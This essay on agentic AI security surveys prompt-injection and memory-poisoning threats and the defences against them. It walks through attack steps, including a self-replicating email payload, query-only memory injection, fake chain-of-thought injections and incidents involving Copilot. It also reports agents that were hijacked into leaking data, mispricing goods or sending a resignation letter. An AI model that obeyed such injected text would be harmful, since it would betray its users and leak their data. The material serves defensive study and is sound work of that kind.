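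MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The salary email matches the entry for indirect prompt injection, MITRE D3FEND's *Indirect*. Copying has a separate entry, MITRE D3FEND's *LLM Prompt Self-Replication*, which describes an attacker crafting an injection that makes the model repeat the prompt in its output, so that the prompt can spread to other models and persist on the system. According to the same entry, attackers typically combine this with other malicious instructions, such as data leakage, as the self-propagating salary email does.

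OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of web security risks, published a list for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) explains that the ten entries respond to incidents. One incident behind "agent goal hijack", for instance, is EchoLeak, in which hidden text in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything. Two of the entries cover spreading. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) defines "cascading failures" as a single fault or malicious event that propagates across linked agents, and includes self-replication among the things "rogue agents" may do. The problem with "cascading failures" is that it also covers accidents. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a detection agent that mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, causing other agents to shut down parts of the network.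 SC Media reports that OWASP's symptoms for this category include rapid propagation and spread from one customer's systems to another's, which an administrator might see in both accidents and attacks.

In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies and labelled each of 32 threat families by the part of the system affected, the boundary the attack crosses, the security property it violates, and the kinds of agent system in which researchers have tested it. They listed "threat propagation" as one of the families and chose not to make it a fifth kind of label that any attack could carry.

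| Scheme | Single-target email | Self-propagating email | Does it mark the copying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Transient data attack, with harm at invocation | The same, plus the viral agent loop | Yes |
| Ferrag and colleagues | Input manipulation | Input manipulation | No |
| MITRE D3FEND, for ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection | The same, plus prompt self-replication | Yes |
| Sotiropoulos, for OWASP | Agent goal hijack | The same, plus cascading failures | Partly, since accidents share the category |
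| Baek and colleagues | Instruction hijacking | The same, plus threat propagation | Yes, as a family of its own |

ATLAS makes the clearest distinction, because it defines its entry by what the payload makes the model do. PromptRiskDB's *LLM Prompt Self-Replication*, a third-party copy of the ATLAS entry, lists three mitigations: guardrails on inputs and outputs, guidelines in the prompt, and training the model to be safer. All three try to stop the model from reproducing the payload, but none limits who receives it if the model does.

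There is also less research on spreading attacks. Baek and colleagues examined 22 attack studies that had released code, data or prompts, and found that 16 tested single agents and only six tested several agents together. They warn that these counts describe their selection, not the whole field.

### Least privilege

The oldest way to limit damage is to give a program only the permissions its job requires, for example by barring the office assistant from the payroll folder.

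Permissions should also expire. Sotiropoulos describes a coding assistant with a powerful access token for GitHub, the code-hosting site. During a handover, the token leaks to a less privileged agent, and an attacker who can influence that agent uses the token to make a private repository public. He recommends tying tokens to a particular workflow and checking authority continuously, not just at the start.

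Least privilege can't remove access that an agent needs for its job. An assistant that answers email must be able to read email, and in Sotiropoulos's variant of EchoLeak the attacker asks for earlier messages and their attachments, which are already in the mailbox. Least privilege also doesn't stop parameter manipulation, where the action is permitted but a detail of it is wrong.

### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

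Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, built a system called CaMeL that deals with both the plan and its details. The idea is to settle the control flow, meaning which steps happen and in what order, before any model reads untrusted text. Applied to the office assistant, it would work like this:

1. A privileged model reads the worker's request and nothing else. It writes a short program: fetch the unread emails, decide whether each is routine, draft an answer, send it to the sender.
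2. A quarantined model reads the emails and fills in the blanks, such as "routine: yes" and the text of the draft. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It labels every value with where it came from and who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy and either allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

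The salary email may deceive the quarantined model completely, but that model can only return text, and no line of the program looks for salaries. If the program included a file search to answer suppliers' questions about invoices, the hidden paragraph could change the search term to "salaries", and the interpreter would fetch the spreadsheet. But the spreadsheet is labelled as restricted to payroll staff, so the interpreter would not attach it to an email to an outsider.

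Russinovich recommended this tracking of details after steering failed to stop parameter manipulation. Like any permission enforced in code, the protection covers only what the policies forbid, and somebody has to write and maintain them. Debenedetti and colleagues exclude attacks that change only the text a model produces. If a hidden sentence makes the quarantined model summarise an email wrongly, CaMeL passes on the wrong summary.

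### AgentSpec: rules checked before each action

CaMeL requires a developer to rebuild the agent. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, keep the usual loop and insert a check between the model's decision and the action. A rule names an event that triggers it, one or more conditions, and what to do if all the conditions hold. One for the office assistant might read:

```
rule @inspect_outgoing_files
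trigger
  SendEmail
check
  has_attachment
  !recipient_in_company
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the assistant is about to email an attachment to someone outside the company, the harness pauses and asks the worker whether to send it. A rule can also stop the task, carry out a preset action, or tell the model to reconsider its plan. Telling the model to reconsider is the weakest option against prompt injection, because it returns the decision to a model that may already be following the injected instructions.

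The checks are fast. Evaluating the conditions took 2.83 milliseconds on average for a coding agent whose tasks lasted 25.4 seconds.

The researchers gave the coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as posting sensitive files online. Summing their results across the categories gives 422 cases in which the agent tried to run code, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In two categories the rules flagged none of 58 programs, but the researchers found that those programs didn't contain the requested flaw. Without these two categories the rules caught 333 of 364, or 91%, in line with the paper's claim of over 90%. In tests with a simulated household robot, the rules eliminated hazardous actions in all ten categories of danger. In eight driving scenarios, the vehicle obeyed the traffic rules every time.

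These results are good, but the test favoured the rules. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested, and the danger came from the user's own instructions, not from hidden text. Knowing the risks in advance matters more, because an attacker looks for an action that no rule covers, and the tests included no such attacker. The source of the danger is less important, because a rule about attachments applies no matter who asked for the attachment.

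Such gaps can arise when a model writes the rules. OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules that caught 87.26% of the risky code, but some protected only the system files named in its examples and not similar ones. When asked to prevent dangerous spills, it banned the robot from pouring anything, which also stopped it from watering houseplants. For the robot, the paper reports a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, but elsewhere it describes 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped, which would be recall. If 70.96% is the true recall, the rules missed nearly three in ten dangerous tasks.

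### Checking where things came from

One of the two kinds of provenance check applies to tools. A cryptographic signature can prove, for example, that a calendar tool is the one the company approved and that nobody has altered its code. Yang and colleagues want agents to select tools only through registries of signed tools, instead of guessing from descriptions. They concede that a signature doesn't show what a tool is being used for, so a deceived agent can still do harm with a genuine one.

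The harness can mark all outside data as tainted and track where it goes. If tainted data influences a call that sends or writes something, the harness blocks the call until someone has cleaned the data or approved the action. This is central to what Yang and colleagues call a zero-trust runtime, a design in which no text or tool is considered safe just because of where it sits in the system.

Tracking data through a model is difficult because a mark attached to an email is lost when the model paraphrases the email. Yang and colleagues propose an unalterable record of where data came from, but such a record can show only that the email went in and the draft came out, not how much of the draft the email determined. They list reliable tracking through the model as a task for future research. CaMeL avoids the problem by assuming that anything the quarantined model read may have influenced its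 output, and it gives the output the labels of everything that model read.

The zero-trust design also includes a supervisor model that examines each proposed tool call before it runs. This is in tension with the paper's own criticism of "AI-guarding-AI" systems, in which the guard reads the same hostile text as the agent and can be fooled by it too. An isolated supervisor would read less of that text, but the arguments of an email call include the draft, where the attacker's words would be. Yang and colleagues haven't tested the design.

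### Asking a person

Human approval is the last check before anything leaves the system, and the usual mistake is to ask for it too often. In the AgentSpec coding tests, the researchers judged 58 of the 333 programs that the rules flagged, about 17%, to be harmless. Baek and colleagues list excessive approval requests as a separate threat because such requests can overwhelm the people overseeing the agent.

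OpenAI's Safe Url, a ChatGPT feature, asks users for confirmation less often. It looks for cases where the assistant is about to send a third party information it learned in the conversation. It then either shows the user the information and asks them to confirm, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way.

An approval screen for the office assistant should show the recipient and the attached file rather than the assistant's reason for sending it. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, a finance worker approves a fraudulent payment because the assistant reports that it has verified the policy requirements, but a poisoned memory had influenced the verification.

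### How much usefulness the limits cost

Cohen thought full isolation unacceptable. The defences here isolate agents only partly, and the measured loss in task success is moderate. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system, a relative loss of about 8%. With AgentSpec, the household robot's success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, a relative loss of about 7%. One of the filters in Russinovich's comparison reduced an agent's task success far more, so trying to recognise attacks can impair an agent more than limiting what it can do.

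The averages don't show which tasks account for the losses. CaMeL's planner never reads the emails, so it can't plan for a step that only an email mentions. CaMeL handles "Answer the routine emails" well enough, but it can't handle "Do whatever the accountant's email asks" unless the worker names the permitted actions or approves them one at a time. Steering also had trouble with requests like the second, but it let the attacks through, whereas CaMeL leaves some of the work undone.

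Neither figure includes people's time. AgentSpec's figure, in milliseconds, excludes the wait for the user's answer when a rule requires one, and CaMeL's excludes the time spent writing policies and revising them whenever the company adds a tool.

### When the permitted channel carries the payload

A harder objection is that the office assistant has to send email, which is how the self-propagating attack spreads. Yang and colleagues themselves point out that the viral agent loop can work without any flaw in the code, since it only requires an agent that follows instructions and uses tools it is allowed to use.

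Most of the limits described so far protect secrets, so they stop the agent from sending the salary spreadsheet to an outsider. The copied paragraph isn't confidential, because the attacker wrote it. A rule that checks for sensitive data or attachments can therefore stop the theft but still let the infection spread.

Stopping the copy requires a rule against passing one outsider's text to other people. CaMeL's structure helps if the quarantined model handles each email separately. The hidden paragraph then influences only the reply to its own sender, who already has it, and the instruction to copy it into every reply that day has no effect. But if the worker asks the agent to send the whole team a summary of the morning's emails, the summary can carry the hidden paragraph to them in a transfer the worker requested. Text-only attacks of this kind are outside the scope of CaMeL's defence.

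The stricter rule in the zero-trust design would hold back any outgoing message that tainted text had influenced, including every reply to an outside email. The assistant would only draft messages, and the worker would have to approve each one. That might be acceptable for someone who gets ten emails a day, but not for someone who gets two hundred.

Simpler measures can slow the spread. Sotiropoulos recommends rate limits and separating agents into groups so that a compromised agent can reach fewer others. The harness could also convert drafts to plain text, which would make a white-on-white paragraph visible to reviewers. The payload needs an agent that can send messages at every step, so an assistant that can only draft them breaks the chain unless its owner sends the draft without reading to the end.

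## Training models to resist injected instructions

Developers who train models to ignore injected instructions treat susceptibility to injection as a weakness of the model. If this training worked, the office assistant would read the hidden paragraph and carry on answering the supplier. It would need no rule about the payroll folder and no approval screen. It also wouldn't copy the paragraph into its other replies, which is hard to prevent by limiting its tools.

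Training can probably reduce a model's vulnerability to injected instructions, because training helped to cause it. A newly pretrained model only continues text. Developers then fine-tune it on examples in which the correct output follows the instructions in the text. Chen and colleagues consider this step a core contributor to prompt injection, because the model learns to follow instructions wherever they appear in its input. Fine-tuning on different examples might teach it to follow only some of those instructions.

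A trained model could also handle cases that a fixed permission can't, such as sending salary figures to the accountant when the worker asks but not when a stranger does. Every agent that runs on the model also benefits from the training, even if its owner never writes a security policy.

### Marking the data and ranking the sources

StruQ, which Chen and colleagues built in 2024, was an early attempt. Its filter puts the developer's instruction and the outside data into separate fields, divided by reserved markers. It deletes any text in the data that matches a marker, and repeats this until no matches remain. This blocks a strong attack in which the hostile text contains a fake answer to the first task, a counterfeit marker and then a new instruction, so that the model treats the new instruction as a second request.

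The model still has to learn what the markers mean. Chen and colleagues started with models that had no instruction tuning and fine-tuned them on a standard set of instructions and answers. They left at least half of the examples unchanged and added a second instruction to the data field of the rest, sometimes after a fake answer and fake markers. Every example trained the model to answer only the instruction in the proper field.

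They tested two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B. Before the training, handwritten attacks succeeded up to 96% of the time. Afterwards, none succeeded more than 2% of the time, and ordinary answers were about as good as before. When a second LLM tailored the attacks to each task, they succeeded 9% of the time on Llama and 36% on Mistral. The automatic search for wording, which relies on access to the model's internals, still succeeded against both models more than half the time.

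Chen and colleagues attribute this to StruQ having been trained on injections unrelated to the task, whereas 68% of the tailored injections were closely connected to it. For example, when the task was to navigate to Hollywood, the injection was an instruction to print the attacker's word to signal that the user had arrived.

An agent needs more than two fields, because it takes instructions from both a developer and a user. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) ranks the sources in four levels, from highest to lowest: the developer's system message, the user's messages, the model's own earlier output, and the results of tool calls. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is aligned with the higher-ranked ones. It should ignore a misaligned instruction, or refuse if it can't otherwise proceed.

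The researchers made training examples of aligned and misaligned instructions. For aligned instructions, they had an LLM write a compound request, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it into parts. They placed the parts at different levels and trained the model to respond as if it had received the whole request. For misaligned instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen them. They also had a second model, trained to write confusing injections, plant instructions in search results, and they kept the original answer as the correct one.

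On GPT-3.5 Turbo, this training improved defence against attempts to extract the system prompt by 63%. Robustness to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained none. The training also made the model sometimes refuse harmless requests.

Even with its sources ranked, the office assistant still needs a rule for handling requests in an email. Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction found during browsing or tool use as misaligned. An assistant trained on that rule would ignore a supplier who asks for a copy of an invoice, even if the worker had told it to deal with such requests. Under a looser rule, the model has to judge whether each request fits what the worker wants, and a careful attacker will write a request that passes this check.

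The ranking also depends on the harness labelling each source correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that models learn to give more influence to text with a privileged label, and that attackers have forged such labels to raise the privilege of tool output. Training therefore makes a labelling mistake in the harness more harmful. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) compares placing markers between fields with labelling tokens inside the model, either at the input or in the intermediate layers. An attacker can't type either kind of internal label, but the harness still has to specify which tokens get it.

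### Training the attacker and the defenders together

StruQ's training attacks followed a fixed recipe. Developers can add attacks from human red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its flaws, but such attacks are slow to produce, and a model can learn to resist their particular patterns without resisting new ones. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026), which OpenAI published in July 2026, describes a way to produce attacks continuously. An attacker model learns to write injections while a group of defender models learn to resist them. Both sides learn by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well.

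For an email task, one round would go like this:

1. The training system chooses a task, such as answering a supplier, and one of the defender models.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, such as the body of one email, and what the attack should achieve, such as sending out a private file. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original email.
3. GPT-Red drafts an injection, tries it on the defender and revises it. Sometimes it sees everything the defender did in response. It can also write programs that try many variants.
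4. GPT-Red submits a final version, and the system discards the trial runs.
5. Automatic checks give the attack a reward of zero if it breaks the rules, for example by altering text that a real attacker couldn't reach.
6. The system inserts a valid attack, and the defender continues its work from that point.
7. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. The system then updates both models.

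The defender has to complete the task as well as resist attacks, because a defender rewarded only for resistance could learn never to open emails. Shen and colleagues' acceptance test has the opposite flaw, since a vaccine that does nothing would pass it. In GPT-Red's training, a defender that wrongly abandons a harmless task loses its reward, so the training itself discourages autoimmunity.

Training the attacker against several defenders also matters. In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. A varied group pushed it to search for each model's particular weaknesses. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one didn't always work on the other eight.

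Early in training, the attacks were blunt orders to ignore previous instructions. Later, more sophisticated attacks included the "fake chain of thought", in which a search result imitates the notes a model writes while reasoning, and the defender treats the attacker's plan as its own. The hierarchy ranks a model's own output above tool results, so an injection that passes for the model's reasoning also gets a higher priority. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1 to follow the hierarchy but not against such an attacker, and it resisted only 5.2% of these attacks. GPT-5.6, trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9%.

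The two models differ in many other ways, so a smaller controlled experiment is better evidence for the method. Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could revise its drafts, or an attacker that learned alongside the defender. Defenders trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust. The experiment measured only direct prompt injection.

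OpenAI trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, using about as much computing power as it used for reinforcement learning on its recent main models. It keeps GPT-Red internal because of the skills the model has learned. In one test, GPT-Red attacked an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50. It also got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

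### What the percentages count

OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026) compares the attacker GPT-Red with human red-teamers. Both attacked GPT-5.1 in scenarios that OpenAI had recreated from a public competition and kept out of GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%.

These figures are shares of scenarios, not of attempts, and the target was an older model. Some of GPT-Red's lead comes from testing drafts on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack and did much better when it could try drafts first. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

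The announcement also says that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had benefited most from the training at that point, failed on one-sixth as many attacks in OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark as the company's best production model of four months earlier. This ratio doesn't show how often either model failed, since it would be the same for a fall from 60% to 10% as for one from 0.6% to 0.1%.

In the third result, Sol failed on 0.05% (one in 2,000) of the direct injections that GPT-Red attempted in environments OpenAI had kept out of training.

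Indirect injection, the kind the office assistant faces, succeeded against Sol in 3.77% of attempts, about 75 times the direct rate. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the figures, which OpenAI added to Sol's safety documentation in August. The indirect rate for Luna, a smaller model in the same family, was 2.94%. TechRepublic stresses that these are rates per attempt in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach. The real risk could be lower, because OpenAI tested the model without the other safeguards in its products, or higher, because an attacker can send more than one email.

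In harder tests, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back whole datasets and all the agentic coding tasks from training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in these tests. The failure rates overstate the everyday danger because the researchers selected attacks that were known to work, but a real attacker would also reuse successful attacks.

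In nearly all these tests, OpenAI used its own attacker, GPT-Red, to test its own model after training the model on GPT-Red's output. A low failure rate may partly reflect the model's familiarity with GPT-Red's writing style. Older tests with fixed attacks can't show whether it does, because recent models pass almost all of them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an August update, reports a perfect score for Sol on known injections in connected apps, but GPT-5.3 Instant had already scored 99.8%.

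### Attacks that OpenAI didn't write

OpenAI continued the training for its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect attacks in its internal tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell to about one-eighteenth of what it had been.

The same document includes a test by an outside company, Gray Swan, that used 1,810 attacks from the company's 2026 competitions. The attacks covered coding, computer use and other tools. Gray Swan estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against Sol.

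The two tests measure different things, because Gray Swan's gave an attacker 15 attempts and OpenAI's gave one. If the attempts were independent, Gray Swan's figures would correspond to about 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt, an improvement of about three and a half times. That is far less than the eighteenfold improvement on OpenAI's own tests, which suggests that some of that gain was specific to OpenAI's attacks. Astra also had additional safeguards switched on, so training may not account for all of the threefold improvement in Gray Swan's test. Gray Swan ran the test, but OpenAI published the results.

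Sol's low failure rate on the indirect attacks greatly understated its risk in another of OpenAI's tests. In this test, an agent doing a browsing task could reach a simulated message board, which contained instructions to do things such as disclose private information. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, although it had failed on only 3.77% of the indirect attacks. Both models almost always found the board, but Astra engaged with it in only 27% of runs, compared with 84% for Sol, and never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so 52% isn't the rate to expect in ordinary use.

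### Could training ever solve the problem?

In the talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Natasha Jaques describes the contest between attacker and defender as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Such a game has a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Jaques argues on theoretical grounds that at this equilibrium the defender responds safely to any prompt the attacker can pose.

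The argument gives developers a reason to train both sides together, but it describes the end point of the game, and a real training run may stop well before that. It also doesn't apply directly to GPT-Red, because GPT-Red's game isn't zero-sum. If a defender refuses to open any email, both the attack and the user's task fail, so neither side wins. GPT-Red's rules also limit it to one tool result or a set of unprotected files, so its game doesn't cover an attacker who spreads a deception over a month of emails.

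OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a December post about its browser agent, calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The post describes an earlier attacker, also trained by reinforcement learning, that planted an email with instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the resignation letter.

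The 2026 results are consistent with that statement. In December OpenAI aimed to make attacks harder and more expensive, and by its own measurements it has done so, but Wallace and colleagues wrote in July that robustness was "far from solved". Even at Astra's failure rate of 0.21%, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts of the tested kind would expect about two to succeed. A permission rule that blocks access to the payroll folder would stop all 1,000 from reaching the salary file.

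### A vaccine against a whole class of attacks

In Shen and colleagues' scheme, this kind of training is a parametric vaccine because it changes the model's weights. It supports their view that such changes can protect an agent better than a warning in its prompt. But it targets a very broad pattern, namely any instruction from an untrusted source that conflicts with what the user or developer wants. The same training covers emails, web pages, files and tool results, whereas their L3 would produce a new vaccine in response to a new attack.

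The training is also closer to what Forrest and colleagues wanted from a computer immune system, the ability to handle infections it hadn't encountered before. GPT-5.6 showed some of this ability on the held-out attacks, though almost half the attacks in the hardest set still succeeded.

The December update to Atlas is closer to vaccination in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's attacker found a new class of injections, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against them, and all Atlas users received it. A company that rents its model gets this protection without access to the weights. But if the office assistant's owner discovers a new attack, she has to wait for the supplier to retrain the model, although she can change the assistant's permissions the same day.

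## Attacks on a single agent, and whether each needs its own defence

OpenAI's training treats a hostile instruction as the same problem whether it arrives in an email, a web page or a tool's output. Shen and colleagues expect defences to be more specialised. They write that a vaccine for the agent's reasoning "is ineffective against a tool-layer virus", and therefore argue for several layers of defence.

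The paper offers no experiment to support the claim. Its list of vaccines also includes a "universal" kind, such as extra training on examples of attacks, which is meant to work at every layer. So even within the scheme, the claim can't hold for all vaccines, but it could still hold for most. If it does, whoever runs the office assistant needs a separate defence for each of the four surfaces; otherwise, a few well-placed defences might be enough.

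### Planting records in memory

In *AgentPoison*, the earliest of the main memory experiments, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker a lot of access. They assumed that the attacker could write a few records into the agent's memory or document store and insert a chosen phrase, the trigger, into the user's request. Memory software usually turns requests and records into embeddings and retrieves the records closest to the request. A search program picked a trigger that would move the embedding of any request containing it into a separate region, where the planted records were the closest. The agent then saw several "past cases" that all ended in the attacker's chosen action, such as a sudden stop by a driving agent.

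In tests on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a medical-records agent, the agents retrieved the planted records 82% of the time, and the attack worked from end to end 63% of the time. The abstract's figure of over 80% for attack success is closer to the retrieval rate. Without the trigger, the agents performed almost as well as before. But few outsiders can both write to an agent's memory and insert the trigger into its user's requests.

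Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, removed both requirements. Their attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose users all share one memory. Suppose he wants a hospital's agent to answer questions about patient A with patient B's records:

1. He asks a normal question about patient A and adds a false explanation of why the agent should look under patient B.
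2. The agent reasons accordingly, and the harness saves the question and the reasoning as a record.
3. He asks similar questions with shorter and shorter explanations. The harness retrieves the earlier records as examples, and the model fills in the missing reasoning from them.
4. By the end, his questions look entirely ordinary, but the saved reasoning still leads to patient B.
5. When a doctor asks about patient A, the harness retrieves these records as the closest matches, and the model copies their reasoning.

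On average, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced a malicious record, and 76.8% of the later questions about the victim led to wrong results. The second figure ranged from 57.0% for swapped patients to 98.9% for a shopping agent steered to the wrong product. Harmless questions from other users sometimes weakened the attack. In the patient test, success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of these questions rose from 25 to 100, but the shopping agent remained about as vulnerable. Giving each user a separate memory would block the basic attack, though Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker could still take over someone's account.

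In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) attacked through a document instead. The data-analysis agent they targeted read what looked like project documentation and ran the code in it. The code built a memory store of 100 harmless records and 10 unsafe ones that recommended shortcuts such as skipping data checks or uploading files to an outside server. For 12 ordinary requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (47.9%) were unsafe, although unsafe records made up only 9% of the store.

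This result is weaker than it looks. Srivastava and He measured what the agent retrieved, not whether it then did anything unsafe. The attack also supplied the harmless records, so the test didn't show whether the agent would retrieve the unsafe ones from among records of its real work. An agent that runs code from any document it reads also has a more urgent problem than its memory, because the same code could do damage immediately.

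There is better evidence that MemMorph, the attack that plants three records favouring a dangerous tool, changes an agent's behaviour. Shen and colleagues give its success rate as over 70%. Zhang and colleagues tested it on ten models with 300 harmless records already in memory. Averaged over the models, its success rate was 78% on the MetaTool benchmark and 75% on ToolBench, but 59% on τ²-Bench, where only one model exceeded 70%. The rate also fell to 43.1% when the number of harmless records rose to 2,000.

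Planting a fact, an incident report and a rule that all supported the same conclusion worked better than planting three records of the same type. In one test, the success rates were 78.6% and 59.4% respectively. When the attacker had no direct access to the database and had to plant the records through conversation, the success rate fell by about ten percentage points on average.

### Tool descriptions

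Li and Gao used MCPInspect to count servers with flaws, and Shen and colleagues cite a large benchmark of MCP attacks as having found hundreds of vulnerable servers. These counts indicate how many servers an attacker might exploit, but not how often a poisoned description would make an agent choose the wrong tool or whether a memory defence would help.

Zhang and colleagues come closer, because they ran two tool-poisoning attacks on the same models and tasks as MemMorph. ToolHijacker adds a tool whose description is written to make the agent select it, and ToolCommander puts commands into tool descriptions. The table shows their results averaged over the ten models.

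| Attack | Where the attacker writes | MetaTool | τ²-Bench | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolHijacker | Tool description | 42% | 18% | 20% |
| ToolCommander | Tool description | 28% | 20% | 30% |
| MemMorph | Memory | 78% | 59% | 75% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that memory influences an agent's choices more than tool descriptions do. They may be right, but the comparison favours their own attack, MemMorph, which they designed for these scenarios and allowed to write directly to the database. ToolHijacker was designed to promote a tool the attacker had added, whereas in this comparison an attack succeeded if the agent chose a dangerous tool it already had.

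The three attacks' shared goal matters more in deciding whether each needs its own defence. A scanner that reads tool descriptions could catch the first two but would not read MemMorph's records, so in this case Shen and colleagues are right that a defence for one surface misses an attack on another. A rule requiring a person's approval before any server shutdown would apply to all three.

### Goals, reasoning and false messages

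Goal hijacking replaces the user's task with one the attacker wants. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack called MCFA in which a sufficiently prominent memory overrides the user's explicit instruction. The memory can determine which tools the agent uses, in what order and with what settings. Under the scheme, MCFA is an attack on reasoning, memory and tools at once.

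Attacks on reasoning can also arrive by email. iTnews reports that in 2026 Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, found three ways hidden instructions in outside emails could manipulate Microsoft's Outlook Copilot. The instructions could change the times in a daily calendar summary, insert internal material into a reply to the attacker, or use a forged tool result to make Copilot report that the organisation was under cyberattack.

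The false alarm is an attack on reasoning, while the leak misuses the assistant's ability to write email. Microsoft's fix for both flaws depends on a single setting that marks messages from external senders. If it works, one control at the point where email enters protects against harm on both surfaces. Its reliability is uncertain, because Måløy got past Microsoft's fixes for a related attack on Copilot for Word.

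Messages between agents can do harm without spreading, and two attacks that both use such messages may need different defences. Cryptographic signatures can expose protocol spoofing, in which an attacker impersonates a trusted agent. They don't help with another attack that Shen and colleagues cite, in which agents work together to mislead others with true but selectively chosen information, because the messages really do come from their stated senders. Each statement would also pass a fact check.

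There is less evidence for this surface than for the others. Most of the evidence in the attack studies that Baek and colleagues examined concerned prompts and reasoning, memory and tools.

### A web page that changed Copilot's memory

In June 2026, Måløy disclosed that a malicious web page could exploit the "Summarise with Copilot" feature. According to iTnews, the page made Copilot save an unwanted memory, which persisted across the user's web and work sessions until someone deleted it by hand. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw for every customer organisation, and customers don't need to do anything.

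Companies had already been trying to plant memories for commercial reasons. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026), published in February, describes links that open a user's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt might ask the assistant to summarise a page and to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft traced such attempts to 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. It counted attempts, not successes, and says the effect varied between assistants and over time.

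A similar link can cause immediate harm. Notebookcheck describes CoSnitch, an attack that the security company Varonis demonstrated, in which one click opened Copilot in the victim's signed-in session and ran the attacker's instruction. Copilot searched the victim's inbox, calendar and cloud drive, then sent out what it found by putting it in a web address and fetching that address. Like the advertisers' attack on the assistant's memory, CoSnitch used a prompt hidden in a link. If assistants always showed such a prompt and waited for the user to press send, the user would have a chance to stop either attack.

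Attackers can also plant hostile instructions that an agent reads but acts on only later. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a chain of Copilot flaws that combined delayed tool calls, hijacked long-term memory and data theft into a persistent backdoor. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an assistant reads hidden instructions about the user's schedule in a shared document and does nothing. Days later, an unrelated message triggers the instructions. The assistant then changes its memory, and the attacker starts to receive schedule updates.

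Microsoft's defences mostly act when the assistant writes to memory. Classifiers look for injected instructions and remove them before anything is saved. A second check compares each explicit request to save a memory with what the user wanted, and an audit log records the change. Microsoft also recommends checking memories again when they are retrieved, because a record that was safe when saved may since have become misleading or been tampered with.

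The second check suits the June attack well. A user who asks for a summary hasn't asked the assistant to remember anything, so the harness has grounds to refuse to save a memory, regardless of what the page says. It could do the same if the instruction came from an email or a shared document. Microsoft gives no success rates for any of these defences.

### One attack on three surfaces

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes the longer route from a web page to a tool call. An agent reads a manipulated page, saves a summary as a memory, and retrieves it days or weeks later for a different task. With the office assistant, such an attack could work like this:

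| Stage | What happens | Surface | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The worker asks for a summary of a supplier's web page. The browser tool returns the text, including a hidden false claim that the supplier's auditor should receive copies of all invoice replies. | Tools | A filter that removes invisible text |
| 2 | The model accepts the claim and decides to save it. | Reasoning | Training to ignore instructions in data |
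| 3 | The harness saves a note with the "auditor's" address, which belongs to the attacker. | Memory | A check that the worker wanted a new memory |
| 4 | Two weeks later, the worker asks for a reply about an invoice, and the harness retrieves the note. | Memory | A check on where the note came from |
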